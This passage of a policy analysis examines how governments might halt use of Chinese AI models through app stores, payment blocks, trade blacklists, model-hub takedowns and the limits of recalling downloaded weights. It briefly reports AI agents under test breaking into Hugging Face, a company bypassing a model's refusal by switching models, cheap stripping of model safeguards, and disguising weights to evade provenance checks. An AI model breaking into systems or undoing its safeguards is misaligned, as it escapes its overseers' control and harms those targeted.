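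The office calls its notice a pragmatic way to deal with serious violations by using Europe's digital laws together. It had approached DeepSeek first, and DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU. Christakis prefers an order under Article 9, but that article sets out what an order must contain, and the power to issue one has to come from another law. The GDPR gives Kamp powers over whoever processes the data, and a store that distributes DeepSeek's app does not control what happens to users' prompts. Berlin may therefore have had no power to issue such an order. Christakis's point about the stores still seems right to me as a matter of institutional design, because a company has little reason to take on a difficult legal question when a regulator can't compel its decision.

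Apple acts faster when its own interests are at stake. In July 2026 it removed several apps that "undress" people in photographs, after facing legal action for allegedly allowing such tools in its store (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*). In November it removed the AI chatbot Talkie worldwide after journalists reported on its characters and children (Seyfferth, 2026, *Apple entfernt den KI-Chatbot Talkie weltweit aus dem App Store*). These harms were much easier to recognise than an unlawful data transfer. A worldwide removal also prevents users from downloading the app through a foreign store account, which remains possible when only one country orders the removal.

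### The US law against TikTok

In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law that gave TikTok's owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. After that date, the law barred app stores from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok for users in the United States, and barred hosting companies from providing the servers and related services that supported it. It did not penalise people for using the app.

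A store or host that broke the law faced a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each US user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million US users, so the theoretical maximum for a company that served all of them was $850 billion. Apple and Google could not leave an American penalty unpaid, as Clearview did with its European fines, because their headquarters and much of their business are in the United States.

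The law took effect over one weekend, and the government then stopped enforcing it:

- **17 January 2025:** The Supreme Court upholds the law against a free speech challenge.
- **18 January:** TikTok stops serving users in the United States late in the evening, and Apple and Google remove the app.
- **19 January:** Donald Trump, who is to become president the next day, promises to delay enforcement and to protect the companies involved from liability. TikTok resumes service after about half a day.
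- **20 January:** Trump orders the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days.
- **7 February:** TikTok starts offering its Android app for download from its own website.
- **13 February:** Apple and Google restore the app after receiving assurances from the attorney general.

The hosting companies accepted Trump's promise within hours, but the app stores waited almost four weeks. A presidential order cannot repeal a statute, and the government had five years to sue over a violation, so a later administration could have sought penalties. The stores also had less to lose by waiting, since TikTok was only one of the many apps they carried.

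During those weeks TikTok worked, but nobody could install it from the main US app stores. About a week after the service came back, Cloudflare measured US traffic to TikTok's sites at roughly 10% below the earlier level. Some users may have deleted the app before the deadline or moved to a rival during the shutdown. Even if removal from the stores caused the whole drop, about 90% of the traffic remained. The shutdown of the service itself had stopped nearly all use in one evening.

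### Applying the same law to DeepSeek

A law like the one against TikTok would be weaker against DeepSeek. TikTok relied on hosting companies in the United States, chiefly Oracle, which had American assets to lose. DeepSeek's chatbot runs on servers in China, which another country's hosting ban would not reach. The ban could cover domestic companies that run DeepSeek's models, but only if lawmakers wrote it to apply to the models as well as the app.

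The part of a halt order addressed to app stores would still work. If a statute or binding order named the app, Apple and Google would not have to interpret data protection law themselves, and a penalty they could not avoid would give them a reason to obey even if DeepSeek objected. Berlin had no such statute or order, and no such penalty. A small country's penalties might not be credible if the two companies had few assets there, although they would still risk losing their other business in the country.

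An order to remove DeepSeek's app from stores would not affect its website or the copies already on people's phones. To stop those, the government would need DeepSeek to refuse users in the country, or would need internet providers to block its servers. This limitation matters most for a temporary halt, because most existing users would hardly notice a removal lasting a few weeks, as in South Korea. Over several years, removal steadily reduces use as people change phones and old versions stop working.

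## Payments and trade blacklists

Apple and Google also collect subscription fees for many of the apps they distribute, keep a commission and pass the rest to the provider. A government can order them, along with banks and card companies, to stop handling payments to the provider. Such an order cuts off the provider's income from the country but leaves the service running.

### How a payment block works

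A card payment to a foreign provider involves at least three companies. The customer's bank (the issuer) approves the charge, a card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries the request, and the provider's bank (the acquirer) receives the money. The acquirer may be abroad, but the issuer is usually in the customer's country, where the government can order it to decline the charge. The government can also press the card network, whose contracts let it penalise an acquirer anywhere in the world for serving merchants that break the network's rules.

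In 2006 the US Congress targeted offshore gambling sites by requiring American payment companies to block unlawful bets. Card networks give gambling its own category code, so a bank can refuse every charge with that code. But an AI subscription usually has a general code for software or online services, so to block one provider, a bank needs its merchant name or account number, and the provider can change both.

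| What the user gets | Who can refuse the payment | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription bought in the app | Apple or Google | Subscribing on the website, or using the free version |
| Subscription bought on the website | Issuer or card network | Paying with a foreign card, or using the free version |
| API access | Issuer, or the bank that makes the transfer | Buying access through a reseller or, for an open-weight model, an inference host |
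| Free chatbot | Nobody | All use |
| Downloaded weights | Nobody | All use |

In the invented country used earlier, the app and website together carried 70% of use. Suppose paying subscribers account for a tenth of that 70%, and half of them go back to the free version when their payments fail. A payment block then leaves residual use at 96.5%.

The block may still persuade the provider to leave. By the earlier calculation, a provider with nothing to seize stays in a market as long as the market is worth something to it (V above zero). Once the subscription income is gone, the computing power used to serve the remaining free users may cost more than those users are worth. If so, V is negative, and the provider has a reason to leave without being threatened. This could work against a company that relies on subscriptions, but DeepSeek had little consumer revenue to lose in Italy.

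### Banks and illegal online sellers

The best evidence on payment blocks comes from shops that advertised through spam email. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed the links in three months of spam to the shops behind them, which sold mainly medicines, counterfeit watches and pirated software. They then placed orders and used the card records to see which banks received the money. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. A seller could replace a web address or a server quickly and cheaply, but finding a new bank took time and money. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that Western card issuers refuse certain payments to those few banks.

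Brand owners tried a related method, which McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied in *Priceless*. Investigators bought goods to identify a seller's bank, and the brand owner then complained through the card network. Many sellers lost their accounts. Persistent complaints badly damaged the trade in pirated software, and some of the businesses behind it closed. Online pharmacies coped better by moving to other banks. Sellers also began screening orders to block investigators, which made buying harder for genuine customers.

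These interventions worked because the sellers depended on card payments and few banks would take them as customers. An AI company such as DeepSeek is a lawful business at home and can choose among many banks, so pressure on the banks that process its card payments would achieve less. Card networks also have no general rule against selling access to a chatbot. They may act over particular content, as when Civitai, an American site for sharing image models, lost its card processor in 2025. Otherwise, the government has to give banks a binding order.

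Even then, customers can pay an intermediary. The unofficial resellers described earlier attract users partly by accepting payment methods that the official providers don't. A business can also buy credit from a company that sells access to many models, so that the business's bank sees only that company's name.

### Companies that pay the developer nothing

Ordering banks to block payments to a model developer may not affect companies that use its open-weight models, because they may not pay the developer anything. Airbnb and DoorDash told two US House committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses, but none of that money went to the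 developers.

The committees concluded that spending figures can be a poor measure of how widely companies use AI. A government therefore can't rely on payment records to estimate how much use a halt order would have to stop, or how much continues afterwards.

Governments may have more leverage over the use of newer models. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that some recent licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer. If a government blocked payments under such an agreement, the user would still have a working copy but might have no right to use it commercially. That legal risk would matter to a large company, though it could go back to an older version with a more permissive licence.

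### Two kinds of US blacklist

Governments can also put a foreign company on a trade blacklist. The two main US lists differ in what they forbid:

| | Entity List | Full financial sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Commerce | Treasury |
| Main effect | Americans and others need a licence to supply the company with items covered by US export rules | Americans may not deal with the company at all without permission, and must freeze any of its property they hold |
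| Paying the company for a service | Generally allowed | Forbidden |
| Running weights it has published | Generally allowed | Unsettled |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Entity List. A supplier needs a licence if a listed company is the buyer, the recipient or the end user, and BIS usually starts by presuming it will refuse. For some listed companies, the licence requirement covers only certain items, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025).

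The rules also apply to goods already outside the United States, including some that foreign factories make with American technology. This gives Washington influence over what foreign sellers that depend on that technology supply to the listed company. The rules don't cover what the listed company itself sells or gives away.

### Zhipu's models in the United States

Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but American companies still run its models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the American company that runs the largest model hub. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with a closed American model, but the model's safeguards treated the request as attempted hacking and blocked it. The company then used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own infrastructure, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t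 Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) recounts.

The listing did not forbid this, because Hugging Face ran a published file on its own machines and supplied nothing to Zhipu. Even a purchase would have been lawful in principle, since BIS says a listing "does not create a prohibition on purchases from that person". BIS does advise buyers to be careful with American goods that a listed company resells, because the company may have obtained them illegally. That warning applies much more clearly to a second-hand American chip than to weights that a Chinese company trained and published.

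A customer may pay for access to Zhipu's hosted service, but every prompt goes to Zhipu. If an engineer included unpublished technical data in a prompt, sending it could count as an export to a listed company and require a licence. Running a local copy avoids this problem, so the Entity List is, if anything, a little stricter on the hosted service than on the downloaded model.

The list is mainly meant to limit what a company can build next, and it has had mixed results. In September 2026, 20 months after the listing, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help, and rated its ability as comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release by its developer five months earlier, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

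Zhipu has since fallen behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a much larger model that it had planned to release in November 2026. American companies' defences against distillation have held it up, and a new US rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres could delay it into 2027, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Both measures are separate from the Entity List. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's planned size and which it says performs as well as far larger ones. Cutting a developer's supplies can delay its next model, but it doesn't stop people from using the current one.

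### What full sanctions would change

Full sanctions would end Zhipu's commercial dealings with Americans. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, could put the company on its list of Specially Designated Nationals, whose property Americans must freeze. Subscriptions, API purchases, paid licences and support contracts would become illegal without OFAC's permission. Apple and Google would have to stop dealing with Zhipu over its apps, and many foreign banks would probably stop serving it to protect their own access to US dollars. Wilful violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

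It is less clear whether sanctions would stop an American company from running a copy it had already downloaded. The company would no longer be sending Zhipu money or receiving a service from it, so the legal question would be whether Zhipu still had a property interest in that copy, for example through copyright and the licence terms.

A dispute over Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, gives some guidance on whether sanctions can cover published weights. The Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, including code that ran automatically and that nobody could change or switch off. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that this code was not property, because no one could control it or exclude others from using it. Zhipu likewise can't take back published weights, but it may hold copyright in them and can set licence conditions, so a court could treat them differently.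 Sanctions law also exempts informational materials, which might include published weights.

The president could also declare a national emergency and use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, to restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese AI models. This has been discussed in Washington, and Just Security lists it among several options. Depending on its wording, such an order could cover a sale between two American companies, such as an inference host and its customer, even if the Chinese developer plays no part in it. That would come much closer to halting commercial use than blacklisting the developer, although a company running its own copy might have no transaction to restrict.

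### The proposals to list DeepSeek

Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported in June 2026 that a committee of officials from several departments had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but that the Commerce Department had not published the decision. Zhipu is already on the list. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services and of trying to obtain American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

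The delay was part of a wider freeze that also held up the listing of more than 100 other companies. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. From 2018 to 2024, the Commerce Department added companies to the Entity List every 35 days on average. By 26 June 2026 it had added none for eight months, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026).

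Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) gives another reason. It reports that the department considered listing several Chinese AI developers in 2025, but officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation stopped the plan. Both motives may have played a part. A source told Axios that a listing would effectively bar Americans from using the developers' models without a licence, but this matches neither BIS's description of the list nor what happened with Zhipu. A listing might still deter cautious companies, since BIS says that even permitted transactions with a listed company carry a "red flag".

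Interest in a listing revived in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Talk of a ban led 179 AI companies to sign a letter urging the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Negotiations over restricting the use of Chinese models were still under way in early August, according to a comment quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In September the administration was reportedly still weighing Entity List designations (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). By mid-October it had listed none of the Chinese open-weight developers over the distillation allegations (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

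On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia that it suspected of diverting advanced chips. They included Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, and a local subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). DeepSeek was not among them. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that President Trump had recently defended the commerce secretary's delay over Megaspeed by saying he was being careful not to upset China.

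Putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist would make it harder for the company to get American chips and software, which may be reason enough to do it. But American inference hosts could still sell access to DeepSeek's published models, and other American companies could still run their own copies.

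## Orders to model hubs

A company that wants to run its own copy of a DeepSeek model first has to get the weights, usually from a model hub. An order to the hub applies at the last point before the weights reach machines that the government may never find.

### What a hub can do when ordered

The simplest measure is to delete the model's repository, the page that holds its files. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) let the company remove content that concerned it at any time, without waiting for a court. Hugging Face can also keep the page but block access to the files, as it did in 2022 with GPT-4chan. A YouTuber, Yannic Kilcher, had trained this language model on posts from a notoriously hateful message board and let it post there more than 30,000 times. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) recounts that Hugging Face first considered milder steps, such as adding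 warnings and switching off the feature that let visitors try the model on the page. The company then blocked the model completely.

A hub can also collect information about who downloads a model. Hugging Face calls a model "gated" if users must request access before downloading it. The developer can require them to accept a licence and share the contact details in their accounts. Developers choose this setting themselves, but a government could order it for a model it wanted to limit to vetted users. The hub would then need better proof of identity than an account name and email address.

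Model hubs can also already restrict downloads by country. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in 2024, it withheld from the EU the versions that can interpret images. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes the notice on Hugging Face, which said that downloads were not accessible from the EU. A test page by Hugging Face staff shows that a repository's owner can turn on this restriction with one line in a settings file. The restriction is weaker than a geoblock on a chatbot, because a user who gets round it once can keep the file. It also covers only that repository, so a copy that someone else uploads stays available unless the hub finds it.

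### Which government can compel which hub

Hugging Face, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, and its French company, Hugging Face S.A.S., has an office in Paris, so the United States and France can both enforce an order against it. China can enforce an order against ModelScope, the country's largest model hub. Alibaba and the China Computer Federation started ModelScope, which has more than 140,000 models and 20 million users, according to China Services Info's *From open source debate to on the ground practice* (2026). Other governments have some leverage over Alibaba through its foreign businesses, such as the shopping site AliExpress in Europe.

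DeepSeek's models are on both Hugging Face and ModelScope. The US or French government could have them deleted from Hugging Face, though a US order would be subject to constitutional protection for speech. Anyone could still download the models from ModelScope, and removing them from both hubs would require China's cooperation.

A government with no power over a hub can still ask it to remove content. GitHub requires an official request that identifies the illegal content and the law it breaks. Where possible, it limits the removal to the country concerned. In 2021 a Beijing industry association asked GitHub to remove programs that imitated Xi Jinping's voice. Gorwa and Veale found that many of the pages listed in the request were still accessible from Europe.

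Hugging Face removed two AI models of Xi Jinping singing in 2023. For one, it cited a ban on political use in the licence of the software used to make the model. Its public record of the removal request was partly blacked out. After press reports, Hugging Face said that the rights holder had made the request, but Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether Chinese officials were behind it. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. The removal took effect worldwide because Hugging Face was applying its own rules, which a Chinese order could not have achieved by itself.

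### What EU law requires after a notice

The Digital Services Act treats a model hub as a hosting service, so the notice procedure that Berlin used against Apple and Google also applies to hubs. Like the app stores, a hub must examine a notice but can decide to leave the model up. If it removes the model, it must tell the uploader why, and the uploader can challenge the decision. In France, the media regulator Arcom enforces these duties, according to White & Case's *Lexology Panoramic Online Safety Regulation France* (2026).

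The difficulty is showing that a set of weights is illegal content. This is easiest for a model built to produce illegal images. British law on child abuse material, for example, covers data that can be converted into an indecent image, and Gorwa and Veale think some image models would meet that definition. In July 2026 the European Commission said it was examining a report that Hugging Face gave access to tools for making such material and non-consensual sexual images (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

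An order to remove a general-purpose language model from a hub is much harder to justify. Regulators in Italy and Berlin objected to DeepSeek's chatbot because it sends personal data to China. That objection gives a regulator little reason to demand that a hub delete the model's weights, since a copy running on a computer in Milan sends nothing to China.

A binding order needs a legal basis outside the Digital Services Act. Gorwa and Veale point to the EU's market surveillance rules for unsafe products, which also apply under the AI Act and allow authorities to order online takedowns. These powers fit a finished AI system better than weights alone, which the AI Act treats as a component of a system. The Commission's power over general-purpose models under Article 93 applies to the provider, not the hub.

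EU law also limits how far a hub must search for other copies, because governments may not impose a general duty on hosting services to monitor everything they store. In a 2019 case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook, however, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to remove identical copies of unlawful content, whoever had posted them. Courts could also order it to remove equivalent content if it could find that content with automated tools, without having to judge each item itself. The ruling would plainly cover identical model files, but whether it would cover derivatives depends on how well software can recognise them.

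### Recognising copies and derivatives

A hub can find identical copies of a banned file almost perfectly. It runs each file through a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always produces the same string, and two different files practically never produce the same one. The hub then compares each string with those of the banned files, which takes very little computation even across millions of files. The match doesn't depend on the file's name or who uploaded it.

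But changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. Many ordinary operations do this:

- Compression stores each weight with fewer digits, so that 0.7312 might become 0.75, to let the model run on cheaper hardware.
- Further training shifts many of the weights slightly.
- Merging averages or combines the weights of two models.
- Saving the model in another file format changes the file even if every weight stays the same.

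Some derivatives contain none of the original weights. An adapter, for example, is a small file of adjustments that a user loads on top of the original model. Its string is unrelated to the original's, and it is useless without the original model.

Hubs currently learn about most derivatives from the people who upload them. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name the parent model in the description, and the site uses these labels to list a model's derivatives. The labels are fairly reliable while uploaders have no reason to hide a model's origin, but after a halt order, people who wanted to keep a derivative online would leave them out.

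The hub would then have to compare the models themselves. Further training usually changes the weights so little that parent and child remain far more alike than two models trained separately. Someone can disguise the resemblance without changing how the model works, however. Part of a typical model computes W₂f(W₁x), where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and f is a simple function applied to each intermediate value separately. Let P be a reordering of those intermediate values. Replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ gives

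**W₂Pᵀf(PW₁x) = W₂f(W₁x).**

Reordering a model's weights can leave its output the same for every input, but a number-by-number comparison of the original and reordered files would show little resemblance. In 2025, a team at Stanford University published tests that compare models' weights and internal signals. The tests correctly identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open-weight models. One version is designed to detect related models despite such reordering.

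Another approach compares the models' behaviour, so it also works on a model that the tester can only query. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that gives the same prompts to the suspected parent, the suspected child and a set of unrelated control models, then counts how often the child's output matches each other model's. Some matches are not evidence of a link, because most models continue "the capital of France is" in the same way. The test therefore checks whether the child matches the suspected parent significantly more often than it matches the most similar control.

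Suppose the child agrees with the suspected parent on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 48%. The 14-point gap is about six times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. In trials on more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the models the test flagged were derivatives, and it found 80 to 90% of all the derivatives. The largest model in these trials had about 4 billion weights, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek's R1.

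At those error rates, a larger share of flags would be wrong on a real hub, where most models are unrelated to the banned one. For example, a hypothetical hub holds 100,000 language models, of which 1,000 descend from a banned model. A test that finds 85% of the descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 850 descendants and 990 unrelated models. More than half of the uploaders affected would have done nothing wrong, so staff would have to check each case. The hub would also have to run every model to test it, which takes far more computing power than comparing strings.

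Even with a perfect test, the government would have to decide what counts as a derivative. DeepSeek released R1 alongside six smaller models, which it made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. Their weights come from Qwen and Llama, but much of their reasoning ability comes from R1. An order against "R1 and all models made from its weights" would not cover these six, although they are the versions most people could run on their own computers.

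### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there was no central copy to delete.

Meta responded by sending copyright notices to sites that helped people get the weights. In March GitHub took down llama-dl, a short program that contained no weights but downloaded them from elsewhere. The notices made the files harder to find on the large sites but could not stop people from sharing them by torrent.

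Derivatives appeared within weeks. At the end of March, university researchers released Vicuna, a chatbot made from LLaMA. To respect Meta's licence, they published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, and users added these to their own copies of LLaMA's weights. Anyone trying to evade a halt order could do the same, and a hub searching for copies of the banned file would find none. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so there was little reason to keep pursuing copies of the first.

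A government could not rely on copyright notices to remove DeepSeek's R1 from model hubs. Meta could send such notices because it had not allowed the public to share LLaMA, but R1's MIT licence lets anyone copy and redistribute the model, so reposting it does not infringe copyright. Hugging Face's terms also say that when a user closes an account, the company won't delete copies that other users have made. DeepSeek could take down its own page but would have no right to remove those copies.

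### Civitai's ban on models of real people

The best-documented mass removal of models from a hub took place at Civitai, an American site. It hosted thousands of small adapters that make an image model reproduce a particular person's face and body. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 15% were designed to imitate real people. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced it would ban such models. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

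Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted the models, and users spent it making copies. They organised on the chat service Discord and shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models there, about a tenth of the number deleted. At least that share survived, and people may have kept others on their own computers or posted them elsewhere.

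The models had names such as "LORA" or "Test model" on Hugging Face, so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users found them through a separate archive site, where they could search by a model's old name, old address or SHA-256 string. The reporter found the copies the same way, using a list of deleted models from two researchers. Hugging Face could have used that list to find every identical file. The company did not answer 404 Media's questions, and its content policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people.

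Two studies examined how such models remain available. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 entries for image models made for purposes that the main hubs prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual images. About 41% of the entries were copies that one hub had taken from another. An archive site with no published content policy held 8,318 entries, including 997 (12%) for models that Civitai had already removed. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) followed links shared on a 4chan board for making fake sexual images. Nearly all the explicit models came through one archive, and the original site had deleted 63% of that archive's models at least once.

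The two percentages differ mainly because the studies used different samples. Wang and colleagues searched hubs for forbidden models in general, while Cui and colleagues looked at what a group of committed users shared. Both studies started from models that were still available, so neither percentage measures how likely a deleted model is to survive. The Civitai figures come closer to measuring this.

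Wang and colleagues also describe a mass migration of models from Civitai to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its general content rules and some weeks before it banned models of real people. So many entries on one day look more like a bulk import by the archive than separate decisions by thousands of developers. The tighter rules hardly affected uploads to Civitai, which received 451 new models of real people in April and 446 in May.

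### China's block of Hugging Face

China blocked the whole of Hugging Face, which confirmed the block in autumn 2023 and called it "regrettable". Berger and Shavitt's DNS measurements, described earlier, show that the block was still working in spring 2024.

Chinese developers can still get most of what Hugging Face hosts. A volunteer project called HF-Mirror serves the site's public files from an address that works inside China, and users can download from it by changing one setting in Hugging Face's software. ModelScope, a Chinese site, offers many of the same models. It is unclear how many people use the mirror, but a developer who wants a well-known model has little reason to set up a VPN.

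The Chinese government may not mind, because blocking the site keeps its discussion pages and less popular models away from most people while companies can still get the models they need. Chinese hubs also moderate what they host. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had added 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of their image models. They did this to deter people from reposting the models without permission, because a Chinese site might remove copies that included the phrases.

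Despite the block, Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face for users abroad, and their models accounted for 41% of the site's downloads over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*.

### How fast copies spread

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, counted more than 500 derivatives of it on the site, with 2.5 million downloads in total. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to withdraw it, which is very fast for a halt order. If R1's derivatives appeared at a steady rate, an equally fast order against R1 would have come after about 200 of them had been published.

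Just Security reports that Alibaba's Qwen models now have more than 200,000 derivatives. Checking each one for ten minutes would take a hub about 33,000 hours, or roughly 18 people working full-time for a year.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people have a model. Automated systems often fetch the same file each time they start. Gorwa and Veale noted in 2023 that Hugging Face's most popular repositories each reported 40 to 60 million downloads a month, although the whole site had only about 18 million visits. But a company may also download a model once and copy it to hundreds of machines. Just Security also warns that downloads don't show whether anyone has used a model in a product.

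### What removal achieves

Removing a model from a hub, like removing an app from a store, mainly affects people who don't have it yet. Removing an app affects more people over time as they replace their phones, but a company can copy a model's weights to its next server and keep using them.

The case for removing models is that it deters people who would not go to much trouble to find them. Someone who wanted one of Civitai's banned models had to know about the archive site, look up the model there and follow a link to a page with a meaningless name. Wang and colleagues found that 80% of the Hugging Face repositories behind the archive had no description or an empty one. These obstacles probably put off many casual users, although none of these studies compares a model's downloads before and after its removal. The missing descriptions also made it harder for moderators and other users to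 notice what the files were.

A small number of accounts hosted most of the copies. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to 424 accounts. Hugging Face could have removed all of these files by acting against those accounts. The users could have opened new accounts, but they would have had to upload everything again and update the archive's links. An order to the hub holding the files would thus do more than one to the site that listed them.

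An order to a model hub would still not reach companies that had already copied the models. Wang and colleagues found 3,928 entries for these image models at a single inference host, Runware, whose customers can use them without downloading anything.

Removal can also cut users off from new versions. If the large hubs refused all future DeepSeek models, people would have to find them elsewhere or keep using older ones. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. At that pace, an old copy soon falls behind. But the continued use of older DeepSeek models suggests that many users don't need the newest model.

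## Copies already downloaded

A government can take downloaded copies of a model out of use only if it finds the machines they run on, and its ability to find them depends largely on the model's size.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

An open-weight model needs a separate program to run it. Hugging Face's page for Kimi K3, Moonshot's large model of July 2026, gives the steps for one such program, vLLM. One command installs vLLM, and another downloads the weights and starts the model. The example then sends a question to "localhost", which means the same computer, so the question never leaves the machine. Once the files are on the disk, the owner can run the model without a network connection. vLLM also accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so a company can often move its software from a hosted service to its own copy with few changes.

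A developer could build in an off switch, but it would not last. If the program that runs the model checked an expiry date, the user could edit out the check or run the model with another program. If the developer trained the model to stop answering on command, further training could probably undo that. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

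Copying is also easy. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and fits on one portable drive. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in about three and a half hours, and a 15-gigabyte model in two minutes.

A product recall is a poor guide to withdrawing a banned model, because one remaining copy is enough to supply everyone again. A manufacturer that gets back 99% of its faulty heaters has removed about 99% of the danger. But suppose 500 organisations each hold a copy of a banned model, and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it. On average five copies would remain, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Nearly all of the organisations would have stopped using the model, but the government could not count on it staying gone.

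The House committee compares Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone companies installed despite a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace the equipment. The committee expects a model's derivatives to be far harder to trace than equipment, and says that replacing them can take months of work.

Publishing weights also increases the number of places where a model runs. Moonshot ran out of chips within 48 hours of launching Kimi K3 and had to pause new subscriptions, according to *Banning What Beats Us* (Polonis, 2026). Polonis argued that releasing the weights would solve this problem because customers would supply the computing capacity to run the model. A halt order issued before the release could have focused on Moonshot's own service, but one issued afterwards would also have to cover every customer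 with a copy.

### How much memory a model needs

Anyone can store a large model, but few people can run one at a useful speed. AI chips work fast only on weights held in their own memory, and the weights need

**memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.**

The parameters are the model's weights. Developers often train with 16 bits for each parameter and compress the finished model to about 4.

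Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits each it needs 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. The real files are somewhat larger, at about 1.56 terabytes according to the hosting company Featherless AI, because Moonshot left some parts of the model uncompressed. AI servers commonly hold eight chips:

| Chips | Total memory | Can it hold Kimi K3? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 with 141 GB each | 1.13 TB | No |
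| 8 with 192 GB each | 1.54 TB | No, by a small margin |
| 16 with 141 GB each (two servers) | 2.26 TB | Yes |
| 8 with 288 GB each | 2.30 TB | Yes |

A user's post on Kimi K3's Hugging Face page lists working set-ups with eight of the newest Nvidia or AMD chips, which fit in one server. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company, says the model needs more than one server, but that is right only for the first two rows. These are minimum figures. A company serving many customers at once needs many more chips, and Moonshot recommends at least 64, according to the cloud company Northflank.

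The weights of a model with 30 billion parameters take up 15 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter. Adding the research group Epoch AI's allowances for the software and the text being processed brings the total to about 25 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

Many important models fall between these two. DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs about 336 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter and fits in one server. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 and K2.7 also fit in one server, even with older chips, according to Thunder Compute. Kimi K2.7 reproduced the exploit in Amazon's report when Anthropic tested the model. Someone who wants to run it can rent the chips instead of owning a server, and Thunder Compute rents them from $1.09 an hour.

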